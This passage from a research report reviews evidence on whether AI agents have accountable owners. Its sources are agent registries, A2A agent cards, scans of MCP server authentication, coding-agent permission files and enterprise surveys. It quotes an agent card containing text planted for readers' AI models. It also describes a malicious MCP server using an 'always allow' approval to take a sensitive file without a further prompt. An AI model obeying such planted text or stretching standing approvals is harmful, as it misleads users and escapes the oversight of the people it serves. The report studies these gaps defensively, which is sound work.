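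Some platforms register agents on behalf of others, so it would be the opposite mistake to assume that all the agents in one wallet belong to one person. The researchers looked at the 50 addresses on each blockchain that received the most newly registered agents, and connected eight of them to seven platforms or projects. Those eight had received 9,726 agents, 5.6% of all registrations.

The platforms handle the tokens differently. An account associated with Nookplot received 6,975 agents on Base and passed on 6,909, each to a different address. Execution Market passed on 125 of its 194 agents, to 40 addresses. Olas kept 605 in a shared contract (a program on the blockchain that can hold tokens) and linked each one to a separate service. A platform can therefore be an agent's recorded owner for a few minutes or indefinitely, without ever running it.

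Suppose Harrow Tiles had registered pay-01 through a platform that keeps its customers' tokens in a shared contract. Norden Glaze, looking for its missing £4,200, would find the contract's address in the owner entry. The ledger would be accurate and up to date, but it would lead only to the contract of a platform that had no part in the payment. To get any further, Norden Glaze would need the platform's customer records, which the platform might refuse to release.

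Even when a wallet belongs to the right person, it does not give that person control over the agent. The holder can sell the token or change the pointer, but neither stops software running on somebody's server.

ERC-8004 lets an owner designate a separate wallet to receive an agent's payments. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, sampled 746 registered agents that offer MCP services and looked up each agent's wallet, using the owner's address where no separate one existed. They found 605 distinct wallets, so some agents evidently shared one.

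When agents share a wallet or an escrow contract, it is hard to tell which agent a payment was for, even though every transfer is public and the record cannot be altered. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* tried to match payments to agents and found a clear link only when a payment went directly to a wallet that exactly one agent listed at the time. Other payments go through an escrow, an account that holds the money until the work is done. The researchers followed 669 payments that reviewers on Base had cited as evidence, and 668 of them went to the same escrow contract. The escrow later pays an address that, in their data, never matched a wallet listed by a registered agent.

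### Agent cards on the public web

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tried to fetch an agent card from each of 36.1 million registered domains in the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. A card counted as valid if it had all eight fields that version 1.0 of A2A requires.

That filter suited the researchers' aim of building a detector for malicious cards, but it removed any card that lacked a required field, so the 310 cards cannot show how often publishers break the rules. The paper also does not report how many of the 310 omit the optional fields for the provider, authentication or signatures, so it gives no rate of incomplete bindings.

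Two people read all 310 cards and, after discussing ten disagreements, labelled 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. One card included text addressed to the reader's AI model, saying that the card's agent, Einstein, "should be the top recommendation" for blockchain analysis. The labels give some evidence about false information, but they are based only on the cards' text, so a reader could reasonably call a card benign even if the organisation it names had closed or had never heard of the agent.

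Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, collected 22,341 web hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer APIs. Of the 20,185 that answered, 65 served a card, or about one in 310, which is hundreds of times the rate in the larger crawl. Companies that offer APIs are more likely to publish a card than the average website. Lane also tried every host in the catalogue, including developer portals, whereas the larger crawl tried registered domains and could have missed agents on subdomains.

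The count also depends on where the program looks on each host. A2A changed the standard path for cards at version 0.3, and 15 of Lane's 65 providers still used the old one, so a modern client would never find their cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe only the new path, so their larger crawl may have missed similar cards.

Lane reports that ten of the 65 cards passed every structural check and that 41 failed a serious one. Both figures are doubtful because the checks appear to mix versions of the protocol. Lane treats the field "supportedInterfaces" as an error, but version 1.0 requires it. Lane also marks cards down for lacking a protocol version and a URL in places where version 1.0 has no such fields. Other faults are real, such as the wrong format that twelve cards used for their skills.

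Several of the cards that passed do not describe an A2A agent, so the number of cards only approximates the number of agents. The cards from Pydantic, a software company, and Phish.in, an archive of concert recordings, lead to MCP servers. Lane suspects that publishers want a recognised way to describe what they offer to agents and have little interest in the protocol Google designed the card for.

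The only figures for the optional fields come from a sample of 18 cards. *I audited 18 A2A agent cards* reports Pico's May 2026 audit of one card of Pico's own and 17 belonging to others. Two of the 17 named no provider, six declared no way to authenticate, and none had a signature. Pico developed the audit tool for AgentLair, a service that sells a remedy for some of the faults, and acknowledges benefiting from the ranking. The tool crashed on a few cards that declared authentication in an older format, and Pico left them out, which inflates the share without authentication. The post's advice calls the signature field "card_signature", but the A2A specification calls it "signatures", so it is unclear which name the tool looked for. The sample shows that such gaps exist on real cards, but it can't support a percentage for cards in general.

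### Empty records and working agents

The number of registrations depends on the source. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 on 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026, including 238,206 on BNB Smart Chain. Yet their totals for Ethereum and Base, 29,172 and 40,591, are lower than the totals for May, by about 10,000 agents on Base. They used a public registry service's statistics, which may leave some entries out, whereas the May study counted registration events on the ledgers. The percentage of missing files could shift noticeably if the two sources differ particularly in how many empty entries they include.

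A larger problem is that many registrations may have no agent behind them. People reserve names in case they become valuable, test a registration script, or hope for a reward. The descriptions in the files are consistent with this. On Ethereum, 49% of the usable descriptions are too vague to identify a function, 24% are not about an agent, and only 16% state a concrete function. Registrations without a running agent still count as incomplete bindings, even though there are no agent actions for anyone to answer for.

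Researchers have tried to use activity to separate idle entries from the rest. A post by OB-David on an Ethereum research forum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, classed 32,865 of 34,019 Ethereum agents as inactive "zombies" on 9 June 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* classed only 0.9% of registrations on its three blockchains as "genuine", meaning that the file was fairly complete and the owner had done something with the entry after setting it up.

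Both measures depend on activity recorded in the registry, and most of what agents do isn't recorded there. A reader of OB-David's post raised this objection, and OB-David agreed that it was a serious limitation on Ethereum, where fees discourage people from recording anything. If pay-01 had an ERC-8004 entry, it could pay forty suppliers a day through the bank and still count as a zombie. A lack of updates doesn't prove neglect either, because a stable agent may not need any. The number of working agents lies somewhere between the number that look active and the number registered, a range too wide to be much use.

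To find out how many working agents lack a usable binding, researchers would need an independent list of those agents. They could then look up each one and see which parts of its record were missing. A census starts from the records instead, so it misses every agent without a public record. That includes most agents inside companies, whose cards and registries are behind a login.

Some registry entries may have no agent behind them, and these are the entries most often missing files and services. Discarding them would make the registries look much better on endpoints but would change the gap in ownership less, because the remaining entries would still identify their owners only by wallet.

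## Scans of live servers and configuration files

Internet scans look for software that answers at an address, so they can find things that no registry lists. Most of these scans look for MCP servers and check whether each server requires a credential from whoever connects. That requirement affects an agent's binding. If the agent pay-01 holds a certificate but connects to a server that accepts anyone, the server has no verified identity to log.

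In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected candidate server addresses from FOFA and Shodan, search engines that index machines on the internet. They sent each of 28,715 addresses the opening message of an MCP session, and 7,973 replied as an MCP server would. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these and found one false match. Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% had no authentication, 29.00% used static tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth.

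### Servers that accept anyone

Some of the open servers are presumably open on purpose, as a public weather service would be. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers and found mostly tests and demonstrations, with no sign of sensitive data. However, one server that a company had meant for internal use let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. The researchers do not give the sample size, so we cannot tell how often such serious mistakes happen.

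*MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports a newer count from AllMCPs, a directory that contacts the servers it lists. On 30 November 2026, 4,664 of 8,774 hosted servers (53%) returned their full list of tools to a caller without a credential. Another 34% required OAuth and 6% an API key. A server that lists its tools openly can still require a login before it runs any of them.

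The 40.55% figure may have the same weakness, since Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design* that the scan behind it did not call any tools. In one of his own scans, in July 2026, Padilla found that 106 of 464 servers (23%) required no credential for a direct tool call. All 464 had already answered an opening message from an unidentified client. This suggests that the larger figures overstate how many servers let an unidentified agent act, though Padilla's servers came from a different and much smaller pool.

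A missing login is definite and can be counted, but automated risk ratings for MCP servers are much less reliable. In *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, Schipper (2026) runs a scanner that puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. *Rethinking MCP Security* (July 2026) reports that other scanners marked 96.89% of servers as risky, and concludes that those signals are unreliable.

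### Why the OAuth shares differ

Padilla reports that 91.8% of 414 audited servers had no OAuth. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, found OAuth in only 8.5% of 5,205 open-source servers. These figures and the 30.45% from the internet scan come from different samples, and one of them measures something different, so they don't necessarily conflict.

| Servers | How they entered the sample | Credential that the researcher looked for | Share with OAuth |
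| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7,973 | Search engines for internet-connected machines | What a caller must present | 30.45% |
| 8,774 | A public directory | What a caller must present to list tools | 34% |
| 414 | Eleven sources, then a reply to a caller without a credential | What a caller must present | 8.2% |
| 5,205 | Code published on GitHub | What the server itself needs for other services | 8.5% |

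Padilla gathered addresses from registries, search engines and other sources, and sent each one the opening message without a credential. Padilla did not audit servers that replied with an authentication error. OAuth servers often reject such a message, so the audit left out many servers that would have counted as having OAuth.

This effect can be strong. Suppose that, in a hypothetical population of 100 servers, 40 are open, 30 use static keys and 30 use OAuth. If 27 servers in each protected group refuse the opening message, the audit covers 46 servers, three of which use OAuth. It would find that 93% of servers lack OAuth, compared with 70% of the whole population.

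A server without OAuth may still have another login, such as a static token. Padilla nevertheless calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated" in the discussion, which doesn't match the paper's own count of 106 open servers among 464.

When an MCP server connects pay-01 to a bank, the agent logs in to the server and the server logs in to the bank. The scans of live servers cover the agent's login, but Skverer, a researcher at the security company Astrix, examined how servers log in to the services behind them. He searched GitHub for MCP server code and had a language model read each project's README, the page that explains how to install and use it. About 53% of servers used long-lived API keys or access tokens, and another 26.4% mentioned credentials whose type the model could not identify.

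These unidentified cases outnumber the OAuth ones three to one, so the true OAuth share could be well above 8.5%. Skverer reports that about 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the percentages may be based on fewer than 5,205 repositories. A README describes what the programmer expected people to do, but not what an operator later configured or whether anyone runs the code. Astrix sells a product that replaces long-lived keys, and the article promotes it.

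In the two broadest samples, OAuth makes up 30% and 34% of the credentials that public servers require from agents, so the best available estimate is about a third. This suggests that OAuth is used more widely than the impression that hardly anyone uses it would imply.

### Defaults and hosting platforms

A hosting company may add a login to a developer's server without the developer deciding to have one. In June 2025, Sohail (2026, *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*) tried 179 servers from two registries and reached 76. Of those, 56 ran on Smithery, which hosts MCP servers and lists them in its own registry. Smithery puts an OAuth gateway in front of every server it hosts, and 53 of the 56 required authentication. The other three connections failed. Among the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, ten required authentication, seven were open and three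 connections failed.

Sohail cautions that developers who choose Smithery may also care more about security, so the comparison doesn't prove that the platform's default made the difference. But Padilla's explanation for open servers also suggests that defaults matter. MCP began mainly as a way to connect programs on one machine, where the operating system already separates them from outsiders. Padilla writes that the easiest way to set up a server for the web still produces one without a login. The first version of the protocol, released in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers, and OAuth was added to the specification in March 2025. Many servers may have kept their original settings.

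Hosting also affects which servers a scan can find. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their search engines may miss servers behind content delivery networks, which relay traffic for other sites. In Sohail's sample, 65 of the 76 servers were on the network of Cloudflare, a large content delivery provider. The internet scan may therefore have missed many servers that sit behind a platform's login. But AllMCPs, a directory that contacts servers by web address, should not miss servers for this reason, and its open share is even larger. So it is unclear how far the 40.55% is off, or in which direction.

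OAuth doesn't guarantee a sound identity either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers end to end and found at least one flaw in each. In 96.6% of the servers, they found flaws involving dynamic client registration, the fallback that lets a program register itself on the spot. When a server accepts almost any registration, a client identifier in its log proves only that some program asked for one.

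The 119 servers are not a fair sample of OAuth servers. The researchers started from 1,118 that advertised on-the-spot registration, because the others would have needed manual work, and left out those with strict company access controls. On closer inspection, they discarded 387 of the 1,118 as duplicates and 32 more that required no authentication, which casts some doubt on the original counts.

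### Addresses that stop working

An endpoint can go stale within days. Padilla scanned on 21 July 2026 and again three days later, and 193 of the 464 servers in the first scan (41.6%) were missing from the second. Many were probably temporary, such as test servers that a programmer had shut down or servers on laptops that had gone offline.

Far fewer servers disappeared from the AllMCPs directory than between Padilla's scans. According to Aleinikov, AllMCPs removed 16% of its September listings as spam or duplicates, and 6% of the hosted servers added that month were offline by the end of November. One possible reason for the difference is that people tend to list servers they intend to keep. Some of Padilla's 193 servers may also have still been running when his later scan failed to find or reach them.

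Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, reports that the security company Ox Security analyzed three MCP registries and found that more than 2% of 5,095 hostnames no longer led anywhere. Some of these hostnames were available to buy, and a buyer could impersonate the server that the registry still describes.

### How a shared static key hides the caller

Static keys persist partly because the services behind MCP servers leave no alternative. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that not every such service supports OAuth, so many MCP tools need an API key from the user, often by way of a configuration file. At Harrow Tiles, a shared key might hide the caller like this:

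1. Okafor logs in to the company's online accounting service and creates a key. The service stores the key with her account and her permissions.
2. The contractor copies the key into the configuration of an MCP server. Both pay-01 and a second agent, credit-02, use this server for accounting tasks. Okafor keeps a copy for a spreadsheet that downloads balances.
3. The second agent, credit-02, calls a tool that changes a supplier's bank details. The MCP server writes a request to the accounting service and attaches the key.
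4. The accounting service looks up the key and finds Okafor's account. She may change bank details, so the service accepts the request.
5. The service logs the time, the change and Okafor's account.

The entry would look the same if pay-01 had called the tool. It would also name Okafor's account if she had made the change herself. The service identifies the actor from the key alone, and every caller presents the same key. An investigator can use the log to narrow the change down to the people and programs that held a copy of the key, but the service has no list of them.

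The agents' actions appear under Okafor's name because she created the key under her own account, and the two agents can't be told apart because the MCP server uses one key for both. Moving the key to a service account would distinguish the agents from Okafor but not from each other. Giving each agent its own key under her account would tell them apart only if the service logged which key it received, and their actions would still appear under her name.

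*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the service behind an MCP server can identify only the server, not the agent that made the call. The MCP server may be the last place where anyone can record which agent that was, and its record is reliable only if it checks its callers. Huang and colleagues analysed the code of 6,137 servers, ran some of them to confirm the results, and found that 2,846 (46.4%) either had no authorization or reused an earlier approval without checking who was calling.

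That percentage combines several faults and does not show how many of the servers had more than one caller. Reusing an approval may confuse nobody on a laptop with one user and one agent, but on a department's server, an approval Okafor gave for pay-01 could also cover credit-02.

Alternatively, each client can pass its own credential through the server. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* describes this as the safest method in theory, if developers implement it correctly. This method also lets the service behind the server tell the agents apart, provided each has its own credential.

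Static keys don't have to be shared. Harrow Tiles could issue a long-lived key to each agent under a separate account, and could then tell the agents apart in its log as long as nobody copied a key. None of the scans counted how many programs used each key. They found that 29% of live servers require static credentials and 53% of open-source servers use them, which shows where sharing is easy but doesn't measure how often it happens.

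*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a count by the security company GitGuardian, which found 24,008 leaked secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them valid. Strangers can use a working key once it is public, and the paper describes several incidents in which attackers stole or misused such credentials. It also lists "missing attribution" as a separate failure, in which a service cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of its human user.

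### Permission limits in configuration files

Coding agents can often edit files and run commands on a developer's machine, so limits on their permissions matter. Developers can keep some of those limits in configuration files next to the code, where researchers can read them. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, analysed 10,008 public GitHub repositories that contained 6,145 agent configuration files. Only 31 of these files (0.5%) declared permission limits.

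Madatha compared them with workflow files for GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs, such as tests, when somebody changes the code. Of 24,436 workflow files, 8,158 (33.39%) declared permissions. The comparison is sensible in principle, because workflows also let software act on a repository without supervision.

The paper calls the figure for agents "indicative" because its parser, the program that extracts the limits, is fragile. Agent configuration has no standard way to express permissions. Madatha removed six of 37 matches by hand as false, and with only 31 left, a few more errors would change the result noticeably. (Another passage gives the number of matches as 19, which cannot be right if 31 were genuine.) The parser would also miss limits written in a form it did not recognise, and these would count as absent. Even if it missed nine limits for every one it found, the share would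 be only 5%.

The choice of files is a bigger problem than the parser. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) distinguishes settings files, which can contain permissions, from rules and guidance files, which contain plain-language instructions. Madatha counted both kinds together. A guidance file might contain an instruction to write tests for every change, and its author would have no reason to list permissions there. GitHub Actions workflows, by contrast, all use a format with a place for permissions. Madatha infers that developers rarely use permission settings even when a tool offers them, but testing that would require counting settings files alone.

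The same repositories give some evidence about stale configuration. Of the agent files, 58.45% had only one commit, meaning nobody had revised them after adding them, compared with 14.07% of the workflows. Much of this gap comes from age, because the median agent file was four months old and the median workflow was 17 months old.

Madatha therefore also calculated commits per month. The median was 0.4 for agent files and 0.6 for workflows, or 0.4 and 0.75 among files that first appeared in 2024 or later. This correction probably goes too far because it counts the commit that creates a file, which alone gives a four-month-old file a rate of 0.25 but a 17-month-old file only 0.06. The gap in actual revisions is likely wider than these medians suggest. As with registry entries, though, a lack of revisions doesn't prove neglect.

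Madatha is most confident in the finding that 10.1% of files are exact copies of files in other, independent repositories. A developer who copies a configuration may not know who wrote it or why. But the percentage covers both agent files and workflows, and four-fifths of the files counted are workflows, so it doesn't give a rate for agent files alone.

### Grants that are too broad

A file can also specify permissions but grant too many. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, looked for excessive permissions in 2,660 coding-agent setups on GitHub. They defined a setup as a repository with at least two kinds of agent component, such as a settings file, an MCP configuration or a skill (a package of instructions for a particular task, sometimes with scripts).

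| Declaration | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with the relevant component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad execution grant in settings | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% of 533 |
| Broad tool preapproval in a skill | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% of 1,988 |
| Either | 165 | 6.2% | Not reported |

A broad execution grant lets the agent run any command, or use, with few restrictions, a program that can run other code. For example, a setting might let the agent run any Python program. A tool preapproval lets the agent use certain tools without asking while it follows a skill. In Claude Code, a preapproval is a much weaker grant than a permanent setting because it ends with the user's next message and doesn't override rules that block an action or require confirmation.

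Most of the other 97.5% of setups have no settings component in which the scanner could find such a grant, so the 2.5% figure does not show that their permissions are narrow. The 12.6% figure is more informative about projects that have a settings component, although its denominator includes setups with no list of allowed commands. The sample over-represents elaborate projects because Kapner and colleagues excluded repositories that contained only instruction files.

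The team also found an error that two rounds of automated checking had missed. Their scanner treated a wildcard permission for a file-search program as a broad grant because that program can launch other commands. According to Claude Code's documentation, the permission does not cover that use. A second program, which the team had written to check the scanner, contained the same mistake, so its results matched the scanner's. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. Anyone who scans these files needs to know how each tool interprets an entry, and the tools change often.

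Of the 1,063 setups with an MCP configuration, 24.5% named at least one server package without fixing its version. The same entry can then start different software later, even if the file has not changed. An investigator would know the package's name but might not be able to establish which code the agent had used.

### Limits set elsewhere

A settings file can look unsafe even when other controls restrict the agent. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) includes the Claude Code settings for its experiment. One entry allows every shell command, which a scan for broad grants would presumably flag. But the same file blocks web access and several locations where people keep passwords and keys, and it turns on a sandbox, which restricts what those commands can reach.

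Limits can also be set outside the repository. A company can install a policy file on each developer's machine, and developers can have personal settings. An agent whose repository contains no limits may therefore run under strict ones that a scan of GitHub can't find.

Having a company policy does not prove that it was in force. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that if a developer's account lacks permission to read the policy file, every session starts without the policy, and the only trace is a line in the program's status and diagnostic output. A policy file with broken syntax instead stops every session on the machine, so someone will notice.

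Permissions can also widen during a session. In a test that Muncaster describes, Ox Security connected Claude Code to a malicious MCP server. The server first requested a harmless file, and the user approved the request with the "always allow" option. The server then requested a sensitive file and received it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this was the option's documented behaviour. The test used an older model, Haiku 3.5, but the second prompt was missing because of the permission rule.

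To establish what an agent was allowed to do on a particular day, an investigator would need that day's versions of the repository's settings, the user's own settings, the company's policy and any standing approvals. A scan of public repositories captures only the repository's settings.

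## Surveys and inventories inside organisations

Registry counts and internet scans miss most agents inside companies, so the evidence on whether those agents have owners comes from staff surveys, a few interviews, and software that searches company computers for agents. The most direct survey suggests that fewer than half of organisations have a defined owner for most of their agents, but nobody has checked such answers against a full list of an organisation's agents.

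### Four surveys on responsibility

The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that publishes security guidance, works with companies that sell products for controlling AI agents to run surveys about those agents. It produced *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) for Strata and *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) for Zenity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports on a similar survey with Aembit. ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff, polled people about AI systems in general.

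| Survey | Subject of the question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Strata | Whether the organisation can trace agents' actions to a human or system | In all environments 28%; in some 46%; not at all 9%; unsure 16% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Zenity | Share of agents that have defined ownership | 15% chose "76–100%"; 34% chose "26–50%", the most common range |
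| Cloud Security Alliance, with Aembit | Identity under which agents work (several answers possible) | Shared or generic service account 43%; dedicated identity 36%; a human user's identity 31%; unsure 12% |
| ISACA | Who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm | Board or executives 28%; head of IT or technology 18%; head of security 13%; don't know 20% |

Only the Zenity survey asked what share of agents have owners. At most 49% of respondents reported owners for more than half of their agents. This total includes the 15% who chose a range above 75% and at most 34% who can have chosen 51–75%, since 26–50% was the most common range.

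These are percentages of organisations, so a company with ten agents counts as much as one with ten thousand. "Defined ownership" could also mean a named person, a department or a former employee. A respondent who checked the inventory at Harrow Tiles in September would have counted pay-01 as owned, although Okafor had left in June.

The Aembit survey covered a different kind of ownership: which team decides how agents log in and what they can reach. Some organisations reported no identifiable owner for that decision. A company can have a team in charge of agent access and still have no one who answers for a particular agent.

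### "A human or system" and "a human sponsor"

The 28% figure comes from 285 IT and security professionals who answered an online survey in September and October 2025. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), Strata paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and people who answer a survey on agent security are unlikely to be a random sample.

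*The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) describes the ability as tracing an agent's actions "to a human or system", but Strata's summary describes it as tracing them to "a human sponsor". If Harrow Tiles traced a payment to a nightly scheduler, it would have identified a system but not a person. The share of organisations that can always trace an agent's actions to a human may therefore be lower than 28%.

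The other 72% include the 46% who can trace in some environments. Some respondents also had little to trace, since only 40% of the organisations had agents in production, while 31% were running pilots or tests and 19% were planning to deploy within a year.

Strata's summary overstates other results as well. It reports that 44% of organisations use static API keys for agents, but in the Cloud Security Alliance's announcement, the 44% includes organisations that only plan to use them. The summary also claims that nearly 80% of organisations with agents can't tell in real time what the agents are doing or who is responsible for them. It bases this on the finding that only 21% keep a real-time registry. But another 32% keep records that are not real-time, and those records could still name every agent's owner.

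The summary describes ownership of agent identity as "fragmented" because 39% of respondents assigned it to security teams, 32% to IT and 13% to AI security functions. If each respondent could choose only one answer, 84% named a responsible team, and the split is between companies that organise the work differently, which is not a problem for any of them.

### Evidence from bodies that sell no identity product

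ISACA's poll is the largest of the four, with more than 3,400 respondents. ISACA sells AI courses and credentials, not software that manages agents, so it gains less directly than Strata does when organisations feel unprepared.

One in five respondents to ISACA's survey did not know who would be responsible for serious harm. The most common answer was the board or executives. They may be ultimately responsible, but naming them would be little help to someone trying to stop a faulty payment agent outside working hours. Asked how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident, 56% of respondents did not know, 32% said within an hour and 7% said longer.

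These answers cover all AI systems, including those that only make predictions or answer questions. They also reflect what the respondent knows. An auditor may not know how long a shutdown takes even when an engineer in the same organisation has a tested procedure. Still, a binding that only one engineer knows about is of limited use to everyone else in an emergency.

Australia's financial regulator, APRA, engaged with selected large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025. It found that their identity and access management had not yet adjusted to non-human actors such as AI agents, and that they had weak controls over decommissioning, or shutting a system down for good (APRA, 2026). APRA now expects regulated companies to keep an inventory of AI tools and uses, and to assign ownership from design through to decommissioning.

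APRA gives no percentages and does not report how many agents lacked an owner. Its findings are still useful because it has no product to promote and its sample consists of large, closely supervised institutions, which are likely to keep better records than average. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources, excluding vendor marketing, and similarly found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human, limit them to what that human delegated, and contest them afterwards.

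### What practitioners want from an inventory

Unlike percentages, interviews can show why an inventory is hard to keep. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and experts in AI governance at enterprises that were expanding their use of agents. Before anything else, almost all wanted an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. One said, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex."

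Some companies gave employees low-code tools, which let people build agents without programming, and ended up with thousands of agents. These agents usually run with their creator's access. A practitioner in healthcare described how a colleague who is allowed to see patient records can build an agent and share it, which lets everyone who uses the agent see those records too. When one of these users makes a request, the log may show the creator's account, although the creator didn't know about the request.

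Elsayed and Jones propose an "agent card" with fields for the owner, the developer, the agent's connections and evidence that it has no more access than it needs. Unlike A2A's card of the same name, it would include a responsible owner and the agent's own permissions.

Ten interviews can't establish how common any of this is. In a companion survey of 370 executives about what they considered critical, 76.1% gave one of the top two ratings to audit trails of an agent's logic and sources. This measures demand for such trails, not how many companies lack them. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they recommend that governance platforms generate the cards automatically. They also thank Credo AI's experts for their practical perspectives, so some of the evidence may come from inside the company.

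### 18,000 agents where a company had approved 300

Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reports that a Fortune 500 company turned on an automated discovery tool from the security company CrowdStrike in August 2026. The tool found 18,000 agents active on the company's computers, although the company had approved only 300.

This example covers one customer, and CrowdStrike, which sells the tool, chose it. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, described it in the keynote that introduced the product.

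The number also counts agents that nobody had approved, rather than declared agents without an owner. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the 17,700 were "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without the company's permission. The agents included coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. If an engineer has Claude Code on her laptop, she is fairly obviously the person to ask about it, even if no inventory lists it. Some of the 300 approved agents may have had owners who left long ago, but this count would not show which ones.

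CrowdStrike also told investors that there are roughly 90 agents per employee, citing outside research that it did not identify. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the story, because a company with 18,000 agents would have only 200 employees, and Fortune 500 companies are far larger. The ratio may include agents that run in the cloud, but it is no basis for estimating how many agents a company has.

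In a demonstration at the same event, the tool found an engineer's agent and registered it with CrowdStrike's identity service without human involvement. This turns an undeclared agent into a declared one with a credential and would make the inventory more complete, but without anyone having agreed to answer for the agent.

### What respondents and detectors miss

People can report only the agents they know about, and they tend to overestimate how many of their organisation's agents they know. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year, according to TechIntelPro. At least half of the respondents were therefore in both groups, though some may have become confident because they had just found the missing agents. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control of AI, advises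 treating the survey's figures as rough because a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

A detector does not depend on anyone's memory, but it needs a description of what to look for. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes an open-source detector whose catalogue of 39 agent products was out of date before the paper was finished. The detector's developers worried most about agents that were not products, including scripts that call a model through an intermediary, automations written by other agents, and MCP servers started for a single task.

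In bench tests, the detector caught an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three. It missed agents that ran too briefly for a periodic scan to catch, and agents inside WSL 2, a Linux environment within Windows. When an agent reached its model through a shared delivery network, the detector could recognise the agent only for the few minutes that the computer stored the provider's name.

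Even a perfect detector would have trouble identifying an agent's owner. It can find a running program and the account that started it, which may identify the operator, but inspecting the computer can't establish whether anyone has accepted responsibility for the program. Survey respondents can say who is responsible, although they may not know.

A single inventory can also understate what an agent may do. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, analysed a large company's accounts in Microsoft's Azure cloud. An account that can only read data today may have had full control last month and may regain it next month. Parisel found such patterns recurring across 18 separate observation periods. The accounts belonged to software of all kinds, so the study doesn't show how often this happens with AI agents.

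Most of these numbers come from companies that benefit if the problem looks large. Survey sponsors can choose the questions and emphasise the worst answer, and sellers of detectors can count anything that resembles an agent. The same figures then circulate as if they were new. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a research note that pools several sponsored surveys with different methods. The note repeats the 43% and 31% from the Aembit survey, so it is not independent evidence for those figures.

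### How agents lose their owners

Some agents never have an owner. Suppose an analyst at Harrow Tiles builds a trial agent that reminds customers about overdue bills. It works, and within a few months it has become a service the sales team relies on, without anyone having had to decide who is in charge of it.

Companies have procedures for opening, adjusting and closing employees' accounts when they join, change jobs or leave. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that people create service accounts and agents outside this process, often embed their credentials in code, and grant them standing permissions that nobody reviews.

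Other agents start with an owner and lose it. Microsoft calls an agent "orphaned" when its owner leaves the organisation or changes roles, because no one then manages its settings or compliance. *Who Can Say No?* points out that an agent retains its orders but not the reason for them, so it carries on even after whoever gave the orders has moved to other work. In the vendor survey that the paper cites, only one organisation in five had a process for retiring agents.

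Reorganisations can cause the same loss without anyone leaving. Some of the best evidence comes from Facebook and predates today's agents. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that recommended owners for the company's software assets, including scheduled pipelines, which are programs that process data on a timetable. Facebook had about 100,000 of these pipelines and recorded about 10,000 changes of owner in four months. Much of this came from a deliberate effort to correct the records, so it isn't a natural rate of loss, but it does show how much work the records needed at a company that took ownership seriously.

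Facebook also allowed an asset's owner to be a duty rota. A rota stays valid when one member leaves, and it identifies a particular person at any hour, so it avoids the main weakness of an entry such as "Finance team", which names no individual.

When the owner entry is missing, other records may still lead to someone. Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*, studied a company that did not use the standard owner tags on its cloud resources. They built an AI system that searched work tickets, code history, audit logs and staff directories for people connected to 100 resources, such as databases and certificates. For 99 of them, the system proposed at least one person whose connection the records confirmed. A general-purpose coding agent without special preparation did so for 89.

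This suggests that a missing owner entry can often be recovered, at least for resources that people built and discussed in writing. But the system finds people who worked on a resource, and they may never have agreed to be accountable for it. Gilat and colleagues work for the security company Sola Security, tested only one organisation, and used a language model to check the evidence.

### Owners who cannot stop the agent

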